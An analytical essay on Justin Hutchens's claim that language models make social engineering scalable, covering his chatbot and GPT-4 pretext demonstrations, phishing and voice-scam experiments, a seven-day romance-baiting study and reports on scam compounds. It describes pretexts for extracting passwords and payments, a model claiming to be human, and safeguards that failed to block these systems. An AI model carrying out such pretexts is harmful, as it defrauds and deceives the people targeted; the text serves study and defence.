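# Justin Hutchens's argument that language models make social engineering scalable and automated

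## Hutchens's argument and his own demonstrations

Social engineering means getting access, information or money by manipulating a person instead of breaking a technical system. Someone who phones an office, claims to be from the IT department and asks for a password is a social engineer. The false identity and story are called the pretext. The most familiar kind is phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get a click, a password or a payment. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person or a small group. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier and gets a company to redirect a payment. In a romance-baiting scam, the criminal builds an emotional bond over weeks of messages and then steers the victim into a fake investment.

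Slow frauds that depend on exchanging messages with the victim have traditionally needed a person to write the replies. Justin Hutchens, a US security specialist, argues that large language models have removed that need. A large language model (or "language model") is a system that learns from text to predict the next piece of text, and can hold a conversation and follow instructions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known example.

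Hutchens began his career with five years in the US Air Force, working on cyber warfare, threat intelligence and vulnerability management, according to the speaker biography for his 2016 conference talk *OkStupid and Plenty of Phish*. He then became a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems and report how it was done, and later moved into research and development. By the time of his interview for CyberArk's *Adversarial AI's Advance* (2024), he was an "innovation principal" at the technology consultancy Trace3. His 400-page book *The Language of Deception* (Wiley, 2024), which first went on sale in late 2023, sets out his case for a general audience.

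Hutchens traces his interest in the subject to an evening in 2004, when he was still at school. He told the story in ITSPmagazine's *The Language of Deception*, a podcast interview from the week of the book's release. A girl he was dating chatted with him at a party about the pets they had grown up with, and the next day he could not log in to his Gmail account. She had used the name of his first pet to answer his security question and reset his password. Hutchens already knew how to write scripts and exploit systems, but he had not realized he could be so vulnerable without any technical flaw. About ten years later, he tried to automate that conversation.

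### The argument

His case, which he has repeated in much the same form since 2023, has four steps:

1. Manipulating people works better than attacking systems technically. However secure a system is, some people have legitimate access to it, and an attacker who can manipulate one of them can usually get in.
2. Technical attacks scale and manipulation does not. A script can reach hundreds of servers in seconds, while a social engineer has to build rapport with each target, and rapport takes time.
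3. Language models can now conduct the conversation that builds rapport.
4. Manipulation can therefore scale as technical attacks do.

In the second step, the hours a person must spend on each victim limit the number of victims. This limit can be called the human bottleneck, though the phrase is not Hutchens's own. He adds that willing workers are also scarce. He told ITSPmagazine that phone scams often depend on people in poor countries whom criminals exploit, and that only so many people will take part. A criminal with a language model needs no accomplices and can expand for as long as he can pay for computing. Hutchens concedes that for any single victim it makes no difference whether a person or a machine wrote the messages, but his concern is the number of attempts.

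Hutchens bases his claim that manipulation is more effective than technical attack on his years of penetration testing and on what he takes to be general agreement in his field. He offers no figures comparing the two, but his argument does not depend on them. Even if manipulation were only as effective as technical attack, removing the limits that human labor places on it would still matter a great deal.

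The claim that manipulation does not scale needs more qualification. Criminals have sent phishing emails in bulk for decades. Even live chat could be automated before language models, as Lauinger, Pankakoski and colleagues showed in *Honeybot, Your Man in the Middle for Automated Social Engineering* in 2010. Their program relayed messages between people chatting online, so the humans supplied the convincing conversation and the program only had to exploit it. In the best case, 76.1% of recipients clicked the link in a message.

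This trick could not easily steer a multi-turn conversation, a long exchange in which each reply depends on what the other person has said, towards a goal the attacker had chosen. Hutchens's argument is most convincing when it is limited to such conversations, and he often limits it this way himself. On the Phillip Wylie Show podcast, in the episode *Justin "Hutch" Hutchens*, he contrasted a single phishing email with a whole conversation on LinkedIn, or on a company's internal Teams or Slack if the attacker already has access to them.

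### Machines that "hack" people

The best-known line of Hutchens's *The Language of Deception*, from its first chapter, is "the era when machines will hack humans is upon us." He explained to CyberArk that an ordinary visitor to a website sees the page in a browser, while a hacker looks at the protocol that the browser and the server use to communicate, and alters those messages so that the server does something its owner never intended. People have thus hacked machines by learning their languages. Machines can now produce English and most other major languages, and a message in a person's own language can get that person to disclose or do something they otherwise would not.

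The analogy helps explain why language matters, but it is rather loose. A server with a known flaw will usually fail the same way each time an attacker sends the right message, while people vary, and the same person may believe a story one day and dismiss it the next. The analogy also suggests that the machines have intentions of their own, which Hutchens denies. He spends a good part of the book arguing against what he calls the "sentience scare", the fear that AI systems will become conscious and turn on humanity. He thinks the danger comes from criminals using systems that merely seem human.

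### The dating-site chatbots

Hutchens's first demonstration is usually dated to 2014, although he presented it publicly in October 2016, at the ToorCon security conference in San Diego. He deployed chatbots, which at the time relied on fairly primitive rules, on the dating sites OkCupid and Plenty of Fish. The bots made small talk and at some point asked a question of the kind that websites then used for account recovery, such as the name of a first pet or the street where someone grew up. An attacker with the right answer could often reset the person's password, since few services yet asked for a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone.

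Hutchens chose dating sites because of what happened to him in 2004. People getting to know each other often ask about childhood pets, so the question raises no alarm. In the programme for the 2016 talk, he described other uses for the bots, including spreading malware and finding employees of a particular company or government agency through their dating profiles.

Hutchens said on the podcast Barcode that the bots conversed so poorly that anyone who talked to one for long would have realised it was a machine. Yet in short chats of perhaps 10 to 20 exchanges, he said, about 5% of people still gave up an answer. He attributes this to people's wish for connection, which makes them willing to believe a conversation is real.

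Hutchens's central argument is that automation makes even a low success rate useful to an attacker, so the bots do not have to be good at social engineering. A 5% success rate would be dismal for a human, who might manage 20 such chats in a day and get one answer. At the same rate, a program that held 2,000 conversations would compromise 100 accounts, and running another 2,000 would cost very little.

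The 5% figure is approximate. Hutchens gave it as about 5% to both Barcode and ITSPmagazine, and as generally less than 5% to CyberArk. In an earlier interview, ITSPmagazine's *Ethical Dilemmas in the Age of AI* (2023), he said "less than 10%". He does not say in any of these interviews how many conversations the bots held or how he counted a success, so 5% should not be treated as a measurement. His argument still holds at any of these rates. Even at 2%, the same 2,000 conversations would produce 40 accounts instead of 100, which would be a good return for an automated system.

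To get into an account with the answer to a security question, an attacker also has to know which service the person uses, that service has to ask that particular question, and the answer has to be true. In his more careful statements, Hutchens calls these answers "possible" credentials. They would be less useful today because second proofs of identity are now common.

The chatbot project is the only one of Hutchens's conversational demonstrations that he says he ran on members of the public without their knowledge. He later told ITSPmagazine that experimenting on thousands of people without their consent was "probably not the right thing ..."

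### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Hutchens examined Amazon's Alexa, a voice assistant that some hospitals had put in patients' rooms in place of the nurse call button. He and his collaborators found that with less than a minute of physical access they could replace the language model behind the device. When a patient asked for medicine, the device would then prompt them to confirm their name and Social Security number and send the answer to the attacker. The project showed how readily people might trust a familiar object. Human labor still limited the attack's scale, because someone had to visit every device.

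The more important change came when Hutchens discovered GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Its command of conversation astonished him, and he returned to his old idea. GPT-3 had no separate place for instructions and only continued the text it received. To make it play a part, Hutchens had to invent the start of a conversation in which, say, a help-desk worker had already begun asking for a password. The model would carry on from there, and the target never saw the invented opening.

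ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, made that work unnecessary. A developer could now state in plain words who the model should pretend to be and what it should try to obtain. Hutchens regards this as both an improvement and a danger, because the feature that lets a business set up a customer-service assistant also lets a criminal set up a pretext. CyberArk quotes him calling the task "trivial" compared with what it had been. His point is a good one, and it does not depend on how often the models succeed in persuading people, because the skill needed to use them fell sharply in about three years.

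On Barcode, Hutchens described three systems that he and his collaborators built with GPT-4. Each had a pretext, an objective and some information about its target that anyone could find on a social media profile.

- The help-desk system posed as a member of the company's IT staff who needed the target's password to carry out a critical update.
- The Social Security system posed as an official of the US Social Security Administration. It told targets that criminals had obtained their Social Security number and that they qualified for free credit monitoring, for which they had only to confirm some details, including the number.
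- The supplier system posed as an employee of a firm that the target's company already paid. It reported a problem with the firm's bank account and asked the target to change the payment details, which is a standard form of business email compromise.

In his ITSPmagazine interview, Hutchens says he built the help-desk and Social Security systems during his GPT-3 period, so he may well have built them first on the older model and again on the newer one.

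All three kept up full conversations. Hutchens was struck that they often used familiar persuasion techniques without being told to. They appealed to authority by saying that management wanted the matter settled, or that they would be in trouble if it was not. They were also friendly and obliging in a way that invites people to return the favour. OpenAI's safeguards did not prevent any of this.

The three systems show that a language model can maintain a pretext through a back-and-forth conversation and keep working towards a goal without a person guiding it. This covers most of what the third step of his argument requires, but it doesn't show whether people comply. Hutchens doesn't report what share of targets did what the GPT-4 systems asked, give a sample size, or describe any trial on people who were unaware of the test. He says explicitly that he held back from such trials with the GPT-3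 versions because he had come to appreciate the concerns about consent.

An appendix to the book, titled *Attack Optimization with Monte Carlo Simulations* in O'Reilly's online edition, covers simulations in which one language model plays the social engineer and another stands in for the human target. (A Monte Carlo simulation runs a process many times with random variation to see how often each outcome occurs.) These simulations can show which of two approaches works better on a simulated victim. They provide little evidence about how people would respond, because a model instructed to act as an office worker has no job to lose and no memory of a recent security briefing.

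Hutchens has a success rate of 5% for the old, weak chatbots but no figure for the powerful models. Because the two sets of systems asked for different things, the 5% figure does not show that GPT-4 would do far better, though Hutchens's listeners could easily come away with that impression. A person who will happily name a childhood dog on a date may be unwilling to give a password to a stranger, however fluent the stranger is. Only tests on people can show how well the powerful models do, and those tests come from other researchers.

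### Romance scams

None of the three GPT-4 systems is a romance scam, which is surprising given where Hutchens started. His dating-site bots are the closest he has come to one, but they used romance only as cover for a question about pets and did not try to make anyone fall in love or hand over savings.

Hutchens gave a talk called *CatPhish Automation* at the 2023 RSA Conference, a large security industry event. The title plays on "catfishing", the use of a false identity online to draw someone into a relationship, but the abstract refers only to "fraudulent scams and phishing attacks" in general. Hutchens did not mention romance scams when he previewed the talk for ITSPmagazine that April. He described systems that build rapport with a person over any text-based platform, from SMS to Slack. Fraud and social manipulation are among the main themes of his book, but no chapter or appendix title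 refers to romance scams.

The omission matters because human labour limits romance-baiting more than any other form of social engineering. A help-desk pretext can succeed or fail within a few minutes, whereas a romance-baiting scam takes weeks of daily messages before any money changes hands. Hutchens's argument implies that language models can do this work, which would save criminals far more labour than automating a password request. His demonstrations do not test this, since the longest lasted, by his count, about 20 exchanges.

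### Why a language model can build rapport

Hutchens's technical explanation for the models' social skill is uneven. He starts with the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the attention mechanism calculates in parallel how much weight to give to other tokens in the text. In the GPT models, it weighs only the tokens that come before, a detail Hutchens leaves out. He told CyberArk that such a system in effect examines how relevant every word is to every other word, and can therefore pick up subtleties that a person would miss.

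Attention helps explain how a model keeps a conversation coherent, but it explains much less about how a model builds rapport. If a target mentions a sick child in the second message, the model can ask after the child in the twentieth, which a social engineer needs to be able to do. But Hutchens himself pointed out on Barcode that the same architecture, unchanged, can process images or control a robot's movements, and nobody would expect attention to make a robot charming. GPT-3 also had an attention mechanism, and it still needed an invented chat history before it would play a help-desk worker.

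His argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback is stronger. In this stage of training, people judge a model's replies, and the training process makes the kinds of replies they prefer more likely. Hutchens argues that people tend to prefer replies that connect with them, so a process meant to make the models pleasant to use has also made them good at creating an illusion of emotional resonance. This is directly relevant to building rapport. His argument also fits the history, since this kind of feedback is a large part of why ChatGPT followed instructions much more readily than GPT-3.

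This inference has limits. The people who rate replies know that a machine wrote them, and they usually look for accuracy and helpfulness as well as warmth. Liking a reply under those conditions is different from trusting a stranger with a bank transfer. Developers also use human feedback to train models to refuse harmful requests, which hinders criminals, although the refusals did not stop Hutchens in 2023.

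The first chapter of the book offers another explanation, which may be the best. Models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, much of it people talking to one another. Hutchens argues that in learning language they have also absorbed how people express sympathy, humour and kindness. He calls this a form of social intelligence, meaning the ability to understand and navigate social situations. Psychologists hold that people acquire this ability mostly through experience, and he suggests that a language model acquires something like it from the recorded experience of others. Whether or not one accepts the term, the explanation accounts for the behaviour that struck him most. Appeals to the boss's authority are common in office emails and accounts of past frauds, so a model that predicts what a pushy help-desk worker would write next will produce them without being instructed to.

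### What reviewers made of the book

In a March 2024 review for E-International Relations, Abdul Samad called the book "intelligible and engaging" and considered its central idea novel, that the threat comes from the "semblance of sentience" and not sentience itself. His main complaint was that Hutchens considers only malicious uses and says too little about what language models could do for healthcare or education. That is a fair criticism of the book's balance, but it does not address the argument about scale. Freedman (2024) reviewed the book, also under the title *The Language of Deception*, as a writer on education technology. He found it "highly readable" on how AI fakery works and thought that students should learn strategies to avoid being fooled. Neither reviewer asked how often the GPT-4 systems had worked on a real person.

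## Controlled experiments on automated phishing and long conversations

Hutchens's argument depends on language models being able to write personalised lures as well as people can, and to keep up manipulative relationships for days or weeks. A lure is the opening message that gets someone to click or reply. Researchers have tested lures on thousands of people, but the evidence on long relationships comes mainly from one experiment with 22 participants.

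### Personalised emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared automated and human spear phishing on 101 volunteers. The researchers recruited the volunteers around universities by offering a $5 gift card, asked for their affiliation and field of work, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups and measured the click-through rate, the share of recipients who clicked the link in a message.

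- The control group got an ordinary spam email, reworked until email filters let it through. The click-through rate was 12%.
- The second group got an email that human experts had written using established principles of persuasion. The rate was 54%.
- For the third group, a program searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and sent an email based on it, with no human help. The rate was again 54%.
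- The fourth group got emails from the same program, but the researchers could correct them first. The rate was 56%.

The researchers concluded that the automated emails performed on par with the experts'. The automated emails clearly drew more clicks than the spam, but the groups were too small to show that they were as effective as the experts' emails. With about 25 people in each group, one click changes the rate by four percentage points, and the true rates for the automated and expert emails could differ by about 25 points in either direction.

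The two groups' emails also differed in how personal they were. Everyone in the expert group received the same email, which invited students of any discipline to apply for research posts, while each of the program's emails was about the recipient's own work. A tailored email from a machine therefore did about as well as a good mass email from a person. The experiment did not test how well the experts would have done with a profile of each target. It also ended when a recipient clicked the link, which led to a survey, so nobody had to hand over a password or hold a conversation.

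However, the rates may have been higher among volunteers who read the email. Only 60 of the 101 clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, and some of the others may never have read the email.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, compared automated and human-written phishing. They sent emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its regular training in recognising and reporting manipulation. For 3,310 employees, a program collected public web pages, and language models turned these into a profile and then an email. For another 100, a senior security researcher wrote the emails by hand, with five minutes to read similar material and two minutes to write each email. The remaining staff got a generic email, written either by a person or by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

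About 4% of people clicked on the generic emails, whoever had written them. The machine's personalised emails got 330 clicks from 3,310 sent (10.0%), while 24 of the researcher's 99 personalised emails that arrived got a click (24.2%).

The human author's emails therefore did much better than the models' when both were personalised. Human experts also did better in an earlier experiment by Heiding, which Czybik and colleagues summarise. Their emails reached click-through rates of up to 79%, compared with up to 44% for GPT-4's. But the German team used small, freely available models that could run on a single graphics processor, partly to protect the employees' data. When they tried ChatGPT on a few consenting people, it produced better profiles. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 10% figure is weak evidence of what the best ones can do now. The university had also warned its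 staff a week before the emails began, which probably lowered all the rates.

Hutchens's argument does not depend on machine-written emails outperforming human-written ones. The human author spent seven minutes on each email and had a success rate of 24%, so each click took about 29 minutes of work. The machine's emails cost about three cents each, or about 30 cents per click. Hutchens applied the same reasoning to his dating-site chatbots, but with weaker data.

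In the German experiment, the people with the most public information about them clicked significantly less often than those with less. Czybik and colleagues found that models given a lot of material paraphrased it and drifted from the subject, so the emails contained fewer concrete details. The people with the most public information may also have been warier in general, though their response to the generic emails did not differ significantly from other people's.

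Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, tested the effect of detail more directly by asking 180 US workers to judge emails that GPT-4o had written from four amounts of information about them. For emails based only on their workplace, participants said they would open the link 31.9% of the time. For emails based also on their name, job, responsibilities, a coworker and a shared project, the figure was 43.0%. These are stated intentions, and participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, so the results are probably a poor guide to behaviour in a busy inbox.

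Participants explained that accurate details made a pretext believable, but a wrong detail could ruin it, as when an email asked for the lesson plans of someone who did not write any. They also tended to treat a request for a password or a credential check as a warning sign. This is a problem for Hutchens's help-desk system, whose purpose was to obtain a password, and better prose would not necessarily solve it.

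### Older adults and phone calls

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent model-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Each person got one to three emails over a few days, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link in at least one. The paper describes these people as "compromised", though they only opened a link.

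The rate per email was 12 out of 268, or about 4.5%. The experiment shows that some older people click on AI-written phishing emails, but not that older people are harder to fool than students. The emails used shared templates with no research into each recipient, and the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails. The experiment also had no human-written emails for comparison.

Phone calls are closer to what Hutchens has in mind, since the caller has to talk. In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,100 US adults, who heard a recording or read a transcript of a scam call and said whether they would comply. Across five scams, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The figure was 36% for the most effective scam, a call in a cloned voice from a "sister" in distress. Listeners rated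 the best synthetic voices about as persuasive as human ones.

These figures are weak evidence of how many people would comply with a real call, because they count "unsure" answers along with "yes" answers and nobody was actually called. Someone listening to a recording of a stranger's sister doesn't feel the panic that makes the scam work, but also risks no money by saying yes. The comparison between human and synthetic voices is more reliable than the rates, because listeners judged both under the same conditions. How persuasive the caller seemed predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded.

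### The cost of each target

The case for automation is strongest on time and money. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves doing the program's job by hand. Researching a target took about 23 and a half minutes and writing the email another 10, or about 34 minutes together. For 1,000 targets, that is about 567 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work. The program did the same job for about four cents a target, or $40 for 1,000.

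The 34 minutes is a rough figure based on four profiles that two of the researchers compiled, according to *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the same study. At the German researcher's rate of seven minutes a target, 1,000 targets would still take 117 hours, or nearly three weeks of work.

From these costs and the click-through rates, Heiding and colleagues built a model of what phishing earns. The expected profit from one target is:

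*p × q × m − w × t − C*

Here *p* is the chance that the target clicks, and *q* is the conversion rate, the chance that a click leads to money. The payoff from a successful attack is *m*, which they set at $136. The cost of labour is the hourly wage, *w*, multiplied by the hours spent on the target, *t*, and *C* covers model fees and the cost of sending the email. The wage is included because the criminal could have spent those hours working an ordinary job.

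The results below use an average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour.

| | Human expert | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Human time per target | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Model fees and sending | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Hourly profit if 0.6% of clicks pay | −$4.60 | $17.90 |
| Hourly profit if 2.35% of clicks pay | −$2.00 | $94.80 |
| Hourly profit if 7.9% of clicks pay | $6.10 | $338.60 |

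Almost all of the difference comes from time, since click rates are nearly the same. The researchers estimate that building the program costs $16,120. At the middle conversion rate, a criminal would need about 10,200 targets to earn that back. They estimate that automation makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable when it targets large audiences.

Two of the inputs are weak. The researchers had no credible data on how often a phishing click leads to money, so they used conversion rates from legitimate online marketing. They also counted 30 minutes of expert time for every target, although the experts in the experiment wrote one email for the whole group. Spread over 25 people, half an hour is little more than a minute each, which would remove most of the machine's advantage. The researchers reply that one email would not suit a large and varied audience. That is probably true, but in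 that case the experts' 54% might not hold for such an audience either.

A more serious problem for Hutchens's argument is that Heiding and colleagues' profit model leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money. They acknowledge this and say their profit estimates are probably too high because of it. In a fraud that depends on conversation, most of the work comes after the click, and this is the work Hutchens says language models can take over.

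By a rough calculation, 1,000 automated emails at the middle conversion rate produce about 540 clicks and 13 payments, worth some $1,720. If a person then had to spend an hour talking to each of the 540 people who clicked, most of whom would never pay, wages would exceed $2,900 even at the Russian rate, which would wipe out the profit.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, analysed this problem in 2012 in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* Sending emails costs a scammer almost nothing, but answering replies takes time, and most people who reply will drop out before they pay. An absurd story about a Nigerian fortune puts off nearly everyone who is at all suspicious. The few who still reply are the most likely to pay, so the scammer wastes less time. On this account, a more believable email could earn less because it would attract more sceptics.

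Bruce Schneier, one of Heiding's co-authors, and Barath Raghavan replied in a 2023 essay for *Wired* that language models reduce the need for this filter. If a model can hold the conversations, the scammer loses very little time or effort on a false lead in Herley's sense, such as a sceptic who gives up after three days. Scammers can then use believable stories and pursue people who would have dismissed a story about a Nigerian fortune.

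Their reasoning is sound if the models can hold the conversations, and it adds to Hutchens's point about scale, because automation would then change who gets targeted as well as how many. Scammers would still have some reason to filter out sceptics, who can report an account or warn a bank. Human crews still do this. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), scam workers told Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues that they dropped people who kept expressing doubts.

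Estimates for phone scams include the cost of the conversation, so they give some idea of how profitable automated conversations might be. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary of the voice study, estimates that a human caller at US wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the six synthetic voices would earn between $1 and $3 an hour, and the other three would lose money. Even the most profitable voice would have to make calls day and night for 226 days to cover its development costs. These estimates still favour the machine, but they fall far short of a fiftyfold increase in profit. Text conversations would probably be cheaper to run than speech.

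### Seven days of conversation

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a language model can carry on the conversations in a romance-baiting scam. They recruited volunteers from the first author's university and its wider networks for a study they described as being about how people form relationships online. Each participant chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was a language model, but the participants believed both were human.

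Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks, though the researchers kept the relationships platonic. The conversation model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It ran inside software that imitated the way people text, kept track of earlier days and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform a real scammer would recommend.

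The 22 people who finished the week trusted the model more, as measured by an overall score that combined several standard trust questionnaires. If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about seven times in 1,000 (p = 0.007). The gap was clear for emotional trust and felt connection, but it was smaller for reliability and could have been chance. Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model.

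The compliance rate, the share of people who did what their partner asked, was 46% (about 10 people) when the partner was the model and 18% (about 4 people) when the partner was a human.

The result on trust is the stronger of the two. Each participant rated both partners, so differences in how trusting people are cancel out. The result also fits what participants said afterwards. Several described the model as attentive and a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive".

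The gap in compliance is only six people. Gressel and colleagues call it significant, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many participants installed both apps. If all 4 who obeyed the human also obeyed the model, a standard exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. If none of them did, it gives about 0.18, which is weak evidence. The two partners also recommended different apps, for different reasons. The human suggested a puzzle game and the model a productivity tool, which some people may simply have preferred.

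The human partners were also a weak comparison. They were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular work, while people in scam compounds may do this for months under threat of punishment. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers would probably do better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model outperforms an experienced criminal. Hutchens's argument would still hold if the model only came close, since a scammer can run many copies at once.

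Of the 32 people who began the main study, 10 withdrew, mostly because they lacked time or interest. A real target who loses interest is a failure for the scammer, but the study left these people out of its results. Everyone had also agreed to chat every day, which removed one of the hardest parts of the scam, getting a stranger to reply and keep replying. The 46% rate applies to people who had already promised a week of their attention, so it can't be multiplied by the number of messages a criminal might send.

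Some participants wondered whether the model was human, often because it seemed to know so much. One asked whether it was using AI to write its replies, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. When it forgot a participant's name, the participant accepted a simple apology. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight. The result also suggests that the signs were there all week, and that people who liked their new friend found reasons to overlook them.

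Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending savings to an investment site, and a week is short for a fraud that can last months. Researchers could not ethically imitate the fraud more closely, since no university could let them take participants' money or encourage participants to fall in love. In the compounds behind these scams, however, the workers who build trust usually do not take the money either. They hand the victim to a senior colleague, so a model that could only win someone's trust could still do most of their job.

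## Real scam operations and Hutchens's forecasts

Criminals have had cheap access to ChatGPT since late 2022. If Hutchens is right, at least some of them should by now be running scams that are not limited by the number of human workers. Interviews with scam workers, reports from AI companies and crime figures suggest that most operations still rely on human workers, but that language models let the same workers handle more victims, in more languages.

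### Inside the scam compounds

Alongside their seven-day experiment, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-baiting operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers conducted the interviews between 2022 and 2025 and relied on written notes because recordings could have endangered people.

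The insiders described a division of labour with three stages. Low-level workers message large numbers of strangers, then build trust with those who seem rich and trusting enough. Senior specialists then get the money.

In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled the opening and trust-building chats with victims. The remaining 13% were upper management, who took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the technical systems. Gressel and colleagues argue that language models could readily take over the work of the 87%, since it is mostly scripted text. Other operations may divide the work differently.

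If models did all of that work, about 40 people could run a fraud that now takes 300. Those 40 would then limit how far the operation could grow. Insiders consistently said that gangs keep the final stage for their most skilled staff, since one mistake there can waste weeks of work. Hutchens leaves this stage out when he describes a criminal who can expand for as long as he can pay for computing.

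From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers pasted text into it and copied the answer back into the chat. They mostly used it for three things:

- translating messages, for example into Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese
- polishing a rough draft so that it suited the persona, such as an upper-class professional
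- drafting a reply from the victim's earlier messages.

Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using a model to answer several victims at once. Gressel and colleagues had heard of gangs automating the opening messages, but no insider reported a model that handled the whole trust-building stage by itself. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than running a model.

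Hutchens expects a shortage of willing workers to limit these scams, but the gangs overcame that shortage by forcing people to work, which is a problem for his argument. The cost models in the previous section also use an ordinary wage, so they overstate how much automation would save a gang that pays its workers little or nothing.

Even so, copying and pasting has changed the scale of the work. A person still handles every message, but each one takes less time, and a worker who reads only Chinese can now pursue a victim in Spanish. Gressel and colleagues expect full automation as model prices fall and police raids make large compounds riskier to run. Both pressures are real, but this is a prediction, and their interviews ended in 2025.

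### What AI companies have found

Three of OpenAI's reports on criminal networks it has banned from its products show how Cambodian romance scams have changed. In the earliest, *Romance-baiting scam* (2025), the scammers used ChatGPT to translate and to write short comments in Japanese, Chinese and English.

A year later, one scam network had automated part of the conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that the company named "Date Bait", which advertised a fake dating and escort service to young men in Indonesia. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram, where human workers continued the conversation using ChatGPT and automated messages. A "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed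 the man to pay for increasingly expensive "tasks".

Of the three cases, Date Bait comes closest to what Hutchens describes, because a model talked to strangers without a person typing. It also eases the problem Herley identified, because people who were only curious could drop out while talking to the chatbot, before any worker spent time on them.

But OpenAI called this mixture of manual and automated work unusual, and people still ran the later stages. Its investigators also thought that targeted advertising played a large part in drawing people in, and that AI-generated content alone did not determine how well the operations in the report performed. They estimated that Date Bait was defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but this is uncertain because it rests mainly on claims the scammers typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not check.

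The most recent case shows less automation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that probably worked in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. WhatsApp supplied the lead. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and posed as police to demand payment of invented fines. Its members used ChatGPT to create personas, write and translate messages, and forge passports and legal notices.

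Managers also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts. The network also made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that included flights, meals and accommodation. A gang that had automated its conversations would have little reason to recruit chatters, so these advertisements are good evidence that human labour was still the bottleneck in 2026. By the scammers' own account, they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and some victims lost thousands of dollars.

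Other investigators have also found that AI mostly speeds up familiar methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people OpenAI banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working, not designing new ones around it. Microsoft likewise says that manipulation tactics have not changed in decades, although AI makes phishing messages more polished and personal, and gets more people to click.

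For SecurityWeek's *Cyber Insights 2026* (2026), the journalist Kevin Townsend collected predictions from security specialists. He concluded that convincing fake voices, videos and documents were available at the start of 2026, but that criminals still had to combine them by hand. Many of his sources work for companies that sell defences and have a reason to exaggerate the threat, which makes his conclusion that criminals still needed this manual work more believable.

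OpenAI estimated in *Scam operations* (2025) that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the number of uses is a poor measure of harm. Someone checking a suspicious message protects one person, while a scammer may be writing to hundreds.

OpenAI can only see people who use its own models, so a gang that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's records. The interviews have a similar gap, because a group that had replaced its workers with software would leave few former workers to interview. Both sources are therefore weakest on the fully automated scams that Hutchens predicts. They show that large compounds still depend on people, but they cannot rule out that some small groups no longer do.

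### How much money is involved

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the best-known figures for AI-related crime. The public reports online crime to the FBI through the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). In 2025, IC3 received 22,364 complaints that it labelled AI-related, with losses of $893 million. These were 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all reported losses.

| Type of crime | All losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
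|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support fraud | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| All crimes | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Romance-baiting losses can fall under investment fraud, so the low figure in the romance row does not show that AI is rare in these scams.

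The FBI adds the label "AI-related" to complaints that mention AI, whatever the type of crime. The label covers cloned voices and fake celebrity videos as well as written conversations, so the $893 million does not measure automated social engineering. The FBI did not use the label in 2023 or 2024, so nobody can tell from these figures whether such losses are rising.

The AI-related label depends on what victims notice, and they rarely know whether a machine wrote the messages. The FBI notes that AI-related investment losses are a small part of the total and takes this as evidence that many victims do not realize how much AI was involved. The small share alone cannot establish this, because it would also be small if most of these scams had not used AI.

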